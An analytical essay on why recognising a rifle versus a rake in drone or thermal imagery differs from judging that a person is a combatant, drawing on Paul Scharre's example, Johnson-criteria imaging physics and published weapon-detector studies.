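# Recognising a weapon and judging a combatant: what machines and people can each decide

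## What does the example of the rifle and the rake claim?

Armed forces watch people through drone cameras, and software now sorts some of the footage. Part of that work is object recognition, which means assigning something in an image to a class, such as rifle or rake. Deciding that a person is an enemy whom soldiers may attack is a different kind of judgment, although in everyday speech people use the word "identify" for both. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, separated the two with a short example on the 80,000 Hours podcast of 17 December 2025.

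In the example, a drone is looking at a person holding an object in a dark alleyway. Scharre first asks whether the object is a rifle or a rake. He thinks AI could help a great deal with this question, because developers could collect images taken in different light and from different angles, and would "probably" get to the point where the machine does better than people. He then supposes that the object is a rifle and asks whether the person is an enemy combatant. He calls this "a super hard problem" because the answer depends on context and judgement, including how enemies behave in the area. Civilians there may carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves and bandits, for example, without anyone thinking it odd. He adds that a person holding a shovel is an enemy combatant if the watchers have just seen them plant a roadside bomb.

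Scharre mentions darkness but not infrared, so the example doesn't specify what kind of camera the drone carries. He predicts what a large enough set of images would let machines do, but he cites no test. He also uses "combatant" loosely to mean any enemy fighter, that is, anyone with a combat role in an armed force or group. The legal term refers to a member of a state's armed forces in an international conflict.

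Paul Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME that his interest in military robots began in 2007, when a bomb disposal team in Iraq sent out a small robot instead of the technician in a heavy suit he had expected. At the Pentagon he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to its notice of the episode, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025).

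His remarks on visual recognition have differed in emphasis. In *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), an interview with Metis, a research institute at a German military university, he said that people recognise things quickly and quite well (show someone a coffee cup and they know it at once), and argued from this that keeping a person in the loop takes little time. Around the time his book *Four Battlegrounds* came out, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* that machines identify objects in images better than people "in many cases". The remarks are compatible, since people can be good at a task and machines better, but they are a reason to check the forecast about rifles.

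The example illustrates a general test that Scharre had stated just before it. He argues that AI makes sense where people have or can create good data on what good performance looks like, and where they have a clear way to measure improvement. Self-driving cars pass this test because engineers can record a great deal of driving, add simulated driving, try the car on real roads and count the accidents. A system that predicts a surprise nuclear attack fails because nobody has examples of one to train it on. If the system put the chance of an attack at 70%, nobody could check whether that was a good estimate.

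Scharre adds that some answers depend on context and judgement. He treats this as part of the same difficulty, but it is a separate one. Driving also depends on context, since a ball rolling into the road means something different beside a playground. He still considers driving suitable for machines because engineers can measure how often the car goes wrong. Context alone therefore cannot rule a machine out, and his argument depends mostly on whether anyone can check the answers. He allows that a reasoning system might one day bring the surrounding information together, and says only that he would be very cautious about using one this way.

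### Four questions inside one

"Identifying a combatant" covers at least four questions, and evidence that answers one of them may leave the next wide open.

| Question | In the alleyway | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | A rifle, a rake or a shovel | A clearer image, or a look at the thing itself |
| What is the person doing? | Guarding a house, going home from a field, planting a bomb | Longer observation and knowledge of local habits |
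| May a party to the conflict lawfully attack this person now? | The person's status and conduct decide | Facts about the person, set against the legal tests |
| Should anyone use force? | Bystanders, alternatives and consequences matter | A weighing of harms and aims by someone who answers for it |

Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, gives cases in which the second question is the difficult one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that a child crouching by the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to fire. Recognising the child as a child does not establish why the child is crouching there.

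Scharre's experience shows that people sometimes judge whether someone is a combatant without knowing whether he is armed. On a ridge in Afghanistan, his three-man patrol saw a man coming towards them and could not tell whether he had a weapon under his cloak. Scharre got above him with a sniper rifle and heard him talking, perhaps to his goats or perhaps into a radio. The patrol had met supposed herders with radios before. Then the man began to sing, and Scharre relaxed, because a scout was unlikely to sing a report of the patrol's position. Scharre never found out what was under the cloak. He relied on the man's singing and a general sense of how people behave.

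The last two questions can also have different answers. In Scharre's example, an enemy tank parked next to a hospital is a valid target, but attacking it may harm civilians out of all proportion to its military value. Weighing that harm against the military value is partly a legal matter, but it concerns the attack and everyone nearby, while the third question concerns only the target.

People run the questions together partly because they could once answer several of them by glancing at a uniform. Parsa, in *Targeting in International Law*, argues that the military uniform sustained the legal categories of civilian and combatant. A camera can see a uniform, and armies designed uniforms to show status. In 2021 Scharre could therefore list "that's a tank" and "that's an enemy soldier" side by side as things that people confirm very quickly. The person in the alleyway wears nothing that shows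 status, and a rifle is a poor substitute because people also own rifles for reasons other than combat.

Critics of military AI often go further than Scharre. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, asserts that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish a combatant from a child. This claim mixes two of the questions. A camera can record the size, shape and movement that largely distinguish a child from an adult, but whether an adult is a combatant may not be visible. Ramos holds that computers do not see a child, a rifle or a broom, and only compare arrays of pixels with statistical patterns. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it does not contradict Scharre's forecast, which is about how often the machine identifies the object correctly, not whether it understands what a rifle is for.

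### How a classifier learns, and how it errs

The software that would tell a rifle from a rake is an image classifier. Developers start with many images and give each a label, such as "rifle", "rake" or "shovel". The classifier is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, and it turns the brightness values of an image into a score for each class. At first the scores are close to random. A training program compares them with the image's label, works out which small changes to the adjustable numbers would have raised the score of the right class, makes those changes and moves to the next image. After many rounds, the scores mostly fit the labels. Developers then test the classifier on labelled images they kept out of the training, because it may have done well on the training images mostly by memorising them.

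The correct label, called the ground truth, has to be established independently of the classifier. For objects, this is easy. Developers can hand a volunteer a rifle, photograph the scene in poor light from thirty angles, and know for certain what every picture contains. In an older study, *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs*, Rodger, Connor and Robertson trained a classifier on images from a heat-sensing camera. They could report an overall accuracy above 95% because they had correct labels to compare with the classifier's answers.

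Nobody can make ground truth for "enemy fighter" in the same way, because giving an actor a rifle doesn't make him an enemy fighter. A label on real footage usually records what an analyst concluded at the time, so a classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce the analyst's conclusions, including the mistakes. Scharre gives a Cold War example of the effect of bad inputs. The Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers by how much they reported, so the officers filled the system with worthless reports.

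Even for objects, good scores apply only to conditions like those in the training images. Scharre says AI systems often do badly in other conditions, so his imagined database has to cover different lighting and angles. The Metis interview reproduces other researchers' example of a network that labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, then classified it correctly once someone altered the colours.

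A classifier makes a false positive when it wrongly assigns a case to a class, such as by flagging a rake as a rifle. The damage false positives do depends on the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the class. Suppose 10,000 people in a district each carry a long object at night, and 100 of the objects are rifles, a base rate of 1%. If the classifier catches 95% of the rifles and mistakes 5% of the other objects for rifles, it flags 95 rifles and 495 rakes, poles and shovels. It classifies 95% of all the objects correctly, but only about one in six of its flags is right.

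Suppose that one in five of the people with rifles is a fighter, that the others are guarding against thieves, and that every fighter carries a rifle. Of the 590 people flagged, 19 are fighters, or about 3%. A classifier that recognised rifles perfectly would flag 100 people, of whom 20 would be fighters, so better rifle recognition cannot raise the share above 20%. The other 80 are carrying rifles, so flagging them is correct for the class "rifle" but a false positive for the class "fighter".

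In these terms, Scharre's remark about thieves and bandits is about a base rate. Where civilians have left, nearly everyone with a rifle may be a fighter, so recognising the rifle would be almost enough to identify one. In a farming district with bandits, recognising the rifle would be much weaker evidence that the person carrying it is a fighter, even if the image of the rifle were identical.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

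The consequences of a false positive depend on the system that uses the classifier. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets, and a person decides what to do about them. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Scharre prefers to define such a weapon by its functions (sensing its surroundings, identifying targets, deciding whether to attack and carrying out the attack) rather than by how clever it is. The drone in the alleyway could serve either kind of system, so the word "rifle" might appear on a screen for a person to assess, or it might set off a strike.

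Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a separate category for weapons that rely on modern AI, partly because they are unreliable in unfamiliar environments. Under the functional definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have fielded them since the early 1980s. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can use an algorithm to fire at incoming missiles when there are too many for the crew to handle. Horowitz classes a radar-seeking missile as only semi-autonomous, because a pilot first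 judges that there is a legitimate radar to hit.

These older weapons aim at missiles and radars. A missile flying at a warship is a threat because of what it is and where it is going, so recognising it also settles most of the later questions. For a weapon that selects people, recognising the target does not settle those questions. Some reports describe such weapons in use, though the evidence is thin. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones that lost their communications link and then found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders concluded that the drone was fully autonomous because the wreck held a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna.

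Decision support has spread much further, and one American programme, Project Maven, has moved from identifying objects towards identifying targets. A Carnegie Endowment discussion says the project began with the narrow idea, at least in public, of using AI to search drone video for objects. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the project, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System that came out of it. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, that system helped to generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war with Iran.

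## How much can an infrared image show of an object in someone's hands?

A drone over a dark alleyway can carry either of two kinds of night camera. One collects the faint light that the scene reflects from the moon, stars or a distant street lamp. The other collects the infrared radiation that people and objects emit because of their temperature, so it works in complete darkness. Since the 1950s, military laboratories have studied how much detail such devices show, mostly by asking people what they can make out on a screen or through an eyepiece.

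### What a thermal camera records

All objects at ordinary temperatures emit infrared radiation, and they emit more as they get warmer. Air absorbs much of this radiation but lets it through well in two bands, mid-wave infrared (wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometres) and long-wave infrared (8 to 12 micrometres). A thermal camera usually works in one of these bands. Its lens focuses the radiation onto an array of small detectors, and each detector sets the brightness of one pixel.

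Image intensifiers, the tubes in many night-vision goggles, amplify faint visible and near-infrared light, so they need some moonlight or starlight. Short-wave infrared cameras also rely mainly on reflected light, at somewhat longer wavelengths. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report by Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), gives the working range of reflected-light devices as 0.4 to 2 micrometres.

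A tool stands out in a thermal image if it emits more or less radiation than its background, which depends mostly on temperature, whereas in reflected light it stands out if its surface is lighter or darker than the background. Bare metal complicates this because it emits weakly and reflects radiation from its surroundings. After an evening outdoors, a rake is at about the temperature of the air, and the wall behind it may be too. The rake is then hard to see in a thermal image, even if its colour would make it obvious by day. Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, give the example of an army truck whose canvas cover is at the temperature of its surroundings. The canvas shows up in visible light but has no contrast in the infrared.

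An operator can turn up the camera's gain to exaggerate small differences. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs illustrate the limits of this with a tank that has cooled down. More gain makes the tank visible again, but it also amplifies the detectors' random noise, which eventually hides the tank.

A held object often has two backgrounds. Its middle is in front of a warm body, where a cool handle or barrel appears as a dark strip. Its ends stick out in front of a wall or the ground, where the contrast may be much weaker. The ends include the parts that distinguish a rake from a rifle, such as the tines, muzzle and stock, so a thermal image may clearly show that a person is holding something long but not what it is. The observer also needs practice, since Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe thermal images as very difficult for untrained people to interpret.

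### Counting line pairs

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked at what became the US Army's Night Vision Laboratory, proposed a way to measure how much detail a visual task requires. He had observers look through image intensifiers at scale models of military vehicles, with a pattern of parallel bars in the same view. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes the procedure. Johnson increased the distance until observers could only just do a task, such as naming the model of a tank. He then made the bars finer until observers could only just tell them apart at the same distance. He measured the detail required as the number of these line pairs (one dark bar and one bright bar) that would fit across the vehicle's smallest dimension.

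Johnson's method assumes that whatever blurs the vehicle also blurs the bars. If this is right, engineers can test a camera on bars in a laboratory and predict how well soldiers will see tanks with it.

Detection means seeing that something of military interest is there, recognition means placing it in a broad class such as "tank" or "truck", and identification means naming the exact model. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives Johnson's figures as 1.0 line pair for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. At these values, a group of observers has a 50% chance of success. Johnson gave margins of roughly 20 to 25% on each figure.

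Johnson worked before thermal imagers existed, so later researchers had to extend the method to temperature. They showed observers four warm bars and reduced the temperature difference until the bars disappeared, then raised it until the bars were just visible again. Repeating this with finer bars produces a curve of the smallest temperature difference that an observer can see at each level of detail. To predict performance, an engineer takes the target's temperature difference, subtracts what the air removes, and reads from the curve the finest pattern that the observer could still see. Multiplying this by the target's apparent size gives the number of line pairs across it:

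N = f × (size ÷ distance)

Here f is the finest visible pattern, in line pairs per milliradian. One metre covers one milliradian at a distance of one kilometre, so the size is in metres and the distance in kilometres. Doubling the distance halves N.

### From line pairs to a probability

Johnson's figures describe only the 50% point. For other probabilities, engineers use a curve:

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E)

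P is the probability of doing the task correctly, averaged over many observers and targets. N is the number of line pairs the observer can resolve across the target, N50 is the value of N at which P is 50% for that task, and E is an exponent that sets how steeply P rises with N.

With E = 3.8, an observer who resolves twice N50 succeeds about 93% of the time, and one who resolves half of N50 succeeds about 7% of the time. N is inversely proportional to distance, so the success rate drops from about 93% to about 7% when the distance grows fourfold.

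Researchers have not agreed on the exponent. Leachtenauer quotes fixed values of 3.73 and 1.73, and one that grows with the detail, 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50). Vollmerhausen and Jacobs fitted a gentler curve to their data, with an exponent of 1.51 + 0.24(N/N50), although they measure N differently. On their curve, an observer is right about 80% of the time at twice the 50% value and 24% of the time at half of it. If the gentler curve is right, observers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong over a much wider range of distances.

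P also leaves out lucky guesses. In a test with only two possible answers, such as rifle or rake, people who see nothing useful still score 50%. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs correct for this. They also allow for mistakes, because their groups of trained observers got about one answer in ten wrong however clear the image was, though they did not know whether soldiers in the field make as many. With both adjustments, a P of 50% corresponds to a score of 70% in a two-way test. So if people told rifles from rakes 70% of the time, the images would have been clear enough to identify the object in only about half of the cases.

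### What a single number leaves out

The Johnson count uses only the finest pattern that an observer can see. Two cameras might share that limit even though one of them shows coarser details with much better contrast, and the count would rate them as equal. For this reason Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed". Their replacement adds up the visible contrast at every level of detail:

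TTP = ∫ √(C / T(f)) df

C is the target's contrast at the camera, and T(f) is the smallest contrast at which an observer using the camera can see a pattern of f line pairs per milliradian. The sum includes all patterns where C exceeds T(f). Because of the square root, a given increase in contrast adds less when C is far above the threshold than when it is just above it.

Neither measure is enough to determine how hard a particular object is to identify, because that also depends on what else it might be. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that nobody can state how far away a camera can identify a Russian T72 tank without specifying the alternatives. The T72 is easier to tell from an American M60 than from the similar-looking T62. Identifying the 12 military vehicles in one of their test sets took 7.8 line pairs, but only 6.5 after they removed three that resembled others in the set.

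Leachtenauer found the same pattern with printed letters. His observers confused F with P 60 times and never confused F with H, L or T. In another study he reviews, the detail needed to identify aircraft ranged from 3 to 44 lines across the aircraft (about two lines make a line pair), so overall size was a poor guide. He concludes that an observer has to resolve the features that distinguish one object from another. A rake's head may be 35 centimetres wide, so a rake is fairly easy to tell from a rifle when the head is in view. A rifle differs from a plain pole in smaller features, such as the magazine and the grip, which an observer would have to be closer to see.

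### Tests with objects in people's hands

Most of this work concerned vehicles. NATO's official standard for comparing thermal cameras, *Definition of Nominal Static Range Performance for Thermal Imaging Systems* (1995), uses a target based on the front view of a main battle tank. Adomeit (2012) argued in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* that this target no longer suited armies' needs, because their task had become telling friend from foe among people on foot.

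Some years earlier, Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006) had tested smaller objects in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*. They took 12 objects that people hold in one hand, ranging from innocuous to potentially lethal, and photographed each from 12 angles in visible light, mid-wave infrared and long-wave infrared. In the first experiment, they blurred the images step by step and measured how much detail observers needed for a 50% chance of naming the object. In the second, they also reduced the number of pixels to imitate greater distances, and compared the observers' answers with the Army's range predictions. This tested the first experiment's criteria on images like those a real camera might produce.

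Adomeit's test comes closer to the problem of telling a rifle from a rake. He recorded a person holding each of 13 objects in front of the chest, in two infrared bands and at four distances. Seventeen observers then looked at the images for as long as they liked and chose one of 13 names for each, such as AK-47, axe or shovel.

He also redefined the three levels. Detection now means telling whether the person is carrying anything. Recognition means telling whether the object is a long-, medium- or short-range weapon or a piece of civil equipment, and identification means naming it. His preliminary criteria are 2.5, 3.5 and 5 line pairs across a critical size of 0.24 metres, for an object that differs from its background by 1 kelvin (1 °C). A rifle is much longer than 0.24 metres, but models of this kind often define size as the square root of the visible area. A silhouette 90 centimetres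 long and 6.5 centimetres deep would give about 0.24 metres.

By these definitions, telling a rifle from a rake is a matter of recognition. Adomeit regards even a correct answer as only "one clue" to whether someone is a friend or a foe, and says there is no direct way to tell in conflicts where fighters look like civilians.

Adomeit's conditions made the task easier for the observers, who had unlimited time and a fixed list of answers, and always saw the object held in the same place. He says that the criteria need refining with other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the object, and movement. Because the observers had to pick an answer, the results also don't show how often they would have preferred to say that the image was not good enough, which matters in practice.

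In later tests that compared cameras, the results depended on the light. *SWIR, VIS and LWIR observer performance against handheld objects* (2016), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compared a colour camera with a short-wave and a long-wave infrared camera of similar resolution. Fifteen trained observers tried to identify nine civilian and military objects that a person carried by day at five distances. They did best with the colour images, followed by the short-wave and then the long-wave images, but the difference between the two infrared cameras was not statistically significant. Standard measures of contrast could not explain the results, and the researchers suspected that shape matters more once contrast is high enough.

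The ranking of the image types changed at night. For *Assessing handheld object ID performance of digital night vision VNIR/LWIR fusion*, Bergström, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) recorded two-handed objects from the side in a rural, wooded area, using a low-light camera and a long-wave thermal camera. They also combined the two images pixel by pixel, for example by averaging them or keeping the brighter value. Observers tried to identify each object from a set of eight. They did better with most of the combined images than with the low-light image, but worse with most of them than with the thermal image alone. The researchers think the low-light image had too little contrast in that scene, so adding it made the thermal image less clear. They warn against drawing general conclusions from one experiment, but it shows that adding a second camera can make an object harder to identify.

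All these figures describe people looking at images, and the accuracy of software on the same objects needs tests of its own.

### From line pairs to metres

Adomeit's criteria can be used to estimate how close a camera has to be. A line pair needs at least two pixels, one for the dark bar and one for the bright bar. Five line pairs across 0.24 metres therefore need about 10 pixels, so each pixel must cover no more than 2.4 centimetres of the object. If each pixel covers an angle of 0.1 milliradian, it covers 10 centimetres at one kilometre, so the camera has to be within about 240 metres to reach 2.4 centimetres. The same calculation gives the distances for the other two levels.

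| What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Pixels across 0.24 m | Size of one pixel at the object | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is carrying something | 2.5 | 5 | 4.8 cm | 480 m |
| It is a certain kind of weapon, or civil equipment | 3.5 | 7 | 3.4 cm | about 340 m |
| It is an AK-47, an axe or a shovel | 5 | 10 | 2.4 cm | 240 m |

Between about 340 and 480 metres, observers could typically tell that the person is holding something, but not whether it is a weapon.

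These distances are best cases because they assume two pixels for each line pair, which is the theoretical minimum. Leachtenauer calls the conversion "only a crude approximation", and Sjaardema and colleagues report an estimate of three scan lines for each line pair in one television system. At three pixels for each line pair, the identification distance falls from 240 to 160 metres.

If Adomeit's figures mark a 50% chance of success, as such criteria usually do, a commander who wants 90% needs the camera closer. With two pixels for each line pair and an exponent of E = 3.8, it must be within about 135 metres. On Vollmerhausen and Jacobs' less steep curve, it must be within less than 90 metres.

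A camera that shows this much detail covers very little ground. If its image is 640 pixels wide, it covers a width of about 15 metres at a distance of 240 metres. Observers therefore search with a wide view and switch to a narrow one when something looks interesting. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs note that the low requirement for detection comes with a high rate of false alarms, because observers examine and reject many places before they find a real target.

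### Haze, blur, posture and viewing angle

Haze weakens the contrast between an object and its background. If 80% of the contrast survives each 100 metres of hazy air, a difference of 1 kelvin looks like about 0.6 kelvin at 240 metres. Observers need more detail when the contrast is weaker. Sjaardema and colleagues give a formula for detecting vehicles against a simple background, N50 = 0.75 + 0.75/ΔT², where ΔT is the temperature contrast in kelvin. The observer needs 1.5 line pairs at 1 kelvin and 3.75 at half a kelvin. These numbers can't be applied directly to rakes, but they show how fast the requirement can climb as an object approaches the temperature of its background. A complicated background also makes detection harder, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say it can change the range by a factor of four.

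Some of the blur comes from the lens, and no operator can adjust it away. The finest pattern that a lens can pass depends on its diameter divided by the wavelength. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, a lens 5 centimetres across passes nothing finer than 5 line pairs per milliradian. The 240-metre example needs exactly that pattern, but its contrast is zero at this limit, so the drone would need a wider lens or a mid-wave camera. Vibration also blurs the image. A tremor of 0.1 milliradian, less than a hundredth of a degree, smears it by a whole pixel. Compressing the video before sending it adds more blur.

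Software can sharpen or brighten the picture, but it can't reliably restore a feature that the camera didn't resolve. In a 2008 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, increasing the contrast did not significantly improve recognition, and the experimenters suspected that the original images lacked critical features.

Viewing angle changes how much of the object is visible. If someone turns a rifle until it looks half as long, the square root of its visible area falls by about 30%, so the distance for identification drops from 240 to about 170 metres. If the rifle points straight at the camera, only a few centimetres of it may be visible. Leachtenauer reviews a study of television images of fighter aircraft in which correct answers ranged from 59% to 87% depending on the aircraft's orientation. If a drone flies at 200 metres and the person is 240 metres away in a straight line,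 its camera looks down at more than 50 degrees, and the person's head and shoulders may cover the object.

Posture affects how much of an object is visible. Someone who holds a rake away from the body shows its whole outline, while someone who carries it along one leg may hide most of it. Movement sometimes makes an object easier to recognise. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, modellers have traditionally assumed that a moving target needs only two-thirds as many line pairs as a still one. A moving person may also briefly turn the object towards the camera or start using it, and physical security researchers have been interested in distinguishing someone pointing a rifle from someone swinging an axe. But an object under heavy clothing may not appear at all, so Scharre might not have been able to tell what the man on the ridge had under his cloak, even with an excellent thermal camera.

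## How well do machines recognise a held weapon?

Scharre expects software to beat people at telling a rifle from a rake once developers have enough images. Researchers have built many weapon detectors, several for thermal cameras, and often report scores above 90%. But most of these scores come from images of volunteers posing with weapons, and the datasets contain almost no rakes, shovels or other objects that someone could mistake for a weapon.

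### From a video frame to an alarm

A weapon usually takes up a very small part of an image, so many systems look for the person first. One neural network draws a box around each person, and another estimates the position of joints such as the elbows and wrists. The program uses these positions to locate the hands, crops the image around each hand, and passes the crop to a classifier that decides whether the hand is holding a weapon.

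In *Zero-shot neuro-symbolic parsing of body keypoints* (2024), Aljawaheri, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO review several such systems. One classifies only the images of the hands, and its developers report a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the objects it flagged were weapons. Another also uses the person's pose, because people aiming a gun hold their arms in a characteristic way that can be visible even when the gun covers only a few pixels. Aljawaheri and colleagues say that these systems still have trouble when the person is small in the image. Weapon types missing from the training images can also cause many false alarms.

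*Concealed Weapon Detection Using Thermal Cameras* (Muñoz, Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain, describes a program that reverses the order. It first looks for a handgun under someone's clothing, then for a person, and discards any "gun" that lies outside the box around the person. If it finds a gun but no person, it raises the alarm anyway, in case the person detector has failed. The program runs on a phone that a police officer wears on the chest, with a small thermal camera plugged into it.

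The phone processes two frames a second and sounds an alarm only after it has found a gun in four frames in a row. If it wrongly found a gun in 5% of frames, and each mistake were independent of the others, all four frames would be wrong in about one in 160,000 sets of four. In practice the mistakes are often related, since a bunch of keys that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one half a second later. Combining frames therefore reduces false alarms from random noise much more than those from look-alikes.

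### How researchers score a detector

A detector draws a box around each object it detects and assigns the object a class. Its recall is the share of real weapons that it finds, and its precision is the share of its weapon detections that are real weapons. It also gives each detection a confidence score, and the operator sets the threshold a score must reach for the detection to count. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more weapons but raises more false alarms.

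Average precision combines precision at every level of recall into one number, which researchers usually average over all the classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The lenient version requires an overlap of 50%, while the strict version averages the results for thresholds from 50% to 95%. The lenient version is more relevant to the question in the alleyway, because it hardly matters there whether the box fits the rifle tightly.

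### Results from thermal and colour images

Muñoz and colleagues filmed one person in one room with a handgun, a smartphone, keys or nothing hidden under their clothes. *DEF-YOLO* (Bhardwaj, Ramamoorthy and Goyal, 2025) used 25 volunteers (22 in another passage), who hid weapons in various places on their bodies while standing or sitting. *Beyond RGB* (Kambhatla and Khaled, 2025) recorded rifles and handguns on thermal video and trained networks to mark every pixel as "weapon" or "background". *Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection and Classification for Military Personnel and Weapons* (2024) instead used colour frames from 343 YouTube videos that were not filmed to train a detector.

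| Study | Images | Classes | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz and colleagues | 2,402 thermal | Handgun | Short, indoors | Precision and recall both 94.6% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 6,000 thermal | Gun, knife, cleaver, scissors | Not stated | Mean average precision 98.4% (lenient), 70.3% (strict) |
| Kambhatla and Khaled | 9,711 thermal | Weapon, background | Varied, no figures | Average overlap 94.2% |
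| *Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection* | 5,000 colour | Gun, person | Not stated | Recall 66% for guns, 87% for people |

The thermal results look much better than the YouTube result, but the tests were probably much easier. Muñoz and colleagues assigned frames at random to the training and test sets. They kept only one frame in five to reduce duplication, but the same person in the same room still appeared in both sets. An expert labelled the guns from the thermal images, so if a gun was too well hidden to leave any trace in a frame, the detector's failure to find it may not have counted as a miss.

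The researchers then trained the same kind of detector on 358 more varied images that another team had collected. Precision dropped to 50.6%, so about half the detections were wrong, and recall dropped to 70.5%. Muñoz and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of images and the variety among them. Real streets are varied too, so these lower figures may be more informative, although a larger training set would probably improve them.

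Bhardwaj and colleagues don't say whether the same volunteers appear in both their training and test images. On the strict measure, their detector did best with guns (74.1%) and worst with scissors (66.0%), and they say that small or thin objects remain difficult. This may also apply to rakes, which have thin handles and tines.

The score that Kambhatla and Khaled report is an average over weapon and background. Most of a typical image is background, which is easy to mark correctly. If the overlap for the background were 99%, the overlap for the weapon would be about 89%. Their best network also scored almost the same on the training images (94.0%) as on the test images. This could mean that the network learned well, or that the test frames were near-copies of training frames from the same videos.

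On the YouTube data, the detector found only half of the guns with its original settings. The researchers raised this to 66% by starting from a network that already recognised everyday objects and by training it on images of varying size. They use "false positive rate" to mean the share of guns that the detector missed, so it does not show how often the detector reported a gun where there was none.

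### Recognising the aim instead of the weapon

Aljawaheri and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of small weapons by ignoring the weapon and looking at the person's pose. Their program uses existing pose software to mark 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists. It classifies a person as aiming a handgun if the hands, elbows and shoulders are at about the same height and the hands are close together, and as aiming a rifle if the hands and shoulders are at about the same height but the elbows are not. The program measures these distances relative to the distance between the person's ears and shoulders, so that the rules work for people of any size in the image.

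They tested the program on colour frames from the same YouTube collection. With the better of two pose networks, it found 75% of the people who were aiming a weapon, and 83% of the people it flagged were aiming one. The rules need no training images of armed people, which is useful because such images are scarce. But the researchers chose the distances in the rules by trial and error, and they recommend adjusting them for each new dataset.

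The program needed about 30 by 30 pixels on the person's upper body. If the upper body and raised arms measure about 75 centimetres across, each pixel covers 2.5 centimetres. Adomeit's criterion for naming a held object works out at 2.4 centimetres per pixel, so recognising the pose may require about as much image detail as recognising the object. The comparison is rough, because Adomeit tested people viewing infrared images.

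The researchers found this limit by shrinking pictures, all of people who were aiming, so this part of the test could not reveal false alarms. The program still classified about a third of the pictures as "aiming" when the entire picture was 13 by 7 pixels. Some of those correct answers may have been luck, because the pose network places all 17 points whether or not the body is visible.

The researchers also tested the program on three videos from a European Defence Agency field trial in Germany. In two of them, the person was large in the image, and the program classified 95% and 99% of the aiming frames correctly. In the third, the person's upper body covered only about 35 by 35 pixels, and the pose network placed the person's joints in a tree. Cropping the image alone did not help. When the researchers cropped and brightened it, the program classified 14% of the frames correctly. When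 they also sharpened it, the program classified 66% correctly.

The method's rules also rely on a camera at about eye level. From a drone overhead, a raised hand and a lowered one may appear at the same height. The rules cannot distinguish a person aiming a rifle from one holding a broom the same way, and they miss someone carrying a rifle along one leg. The researchers mention infrared only in their plans for future work.

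### What drones have been able to find

Early work on thermal detection from drones dealt with objects larger than a held weapon. Gallagher and Oughton (2022), in *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods*, trained detectors to find people, cars and trucks in colour images, long-wave infrared images, and an equal blend of the two. The blend did best of the three on images from the ground, with a mean average precision of 98.4%, but worst on images from the air, with 86.9% overall and 76.4% for people alone. All of these test images were taken in daytime.

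The detors did worse on new video. The researchers filmed a highway from 60 metres just after sunset, when the asphalt was still warm and the cars stood out less. The best infrared detector found about a third of the cars in oncoming traffic. From the side, the blend found almost five times as many cars as infrared alone. Above a car park, from a height of 76 metres, the blend repeatedly labelled the square cooling units on a shop roof as cars. Cars are far larger than rifles, so a weapon detector tested only on still images similar to its training set may also do worse on new video.

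More recent drone datasets still leave out objects in people's hands. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) contains 7,985 images with the classes tank, drone, soldier and people. *Multimodal Object Detection Dataset for Car and Person Detection* (2026) includes thermal video from 60 metres but covers only cars and people. Muñoz and colleagues say that distance limited a 2022 proposal for an infrared drone that would detect weapons. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for the case Scharre describes, with a drone, a dark street and a long object that might be a rifle.

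### No direct comparison with trained observers

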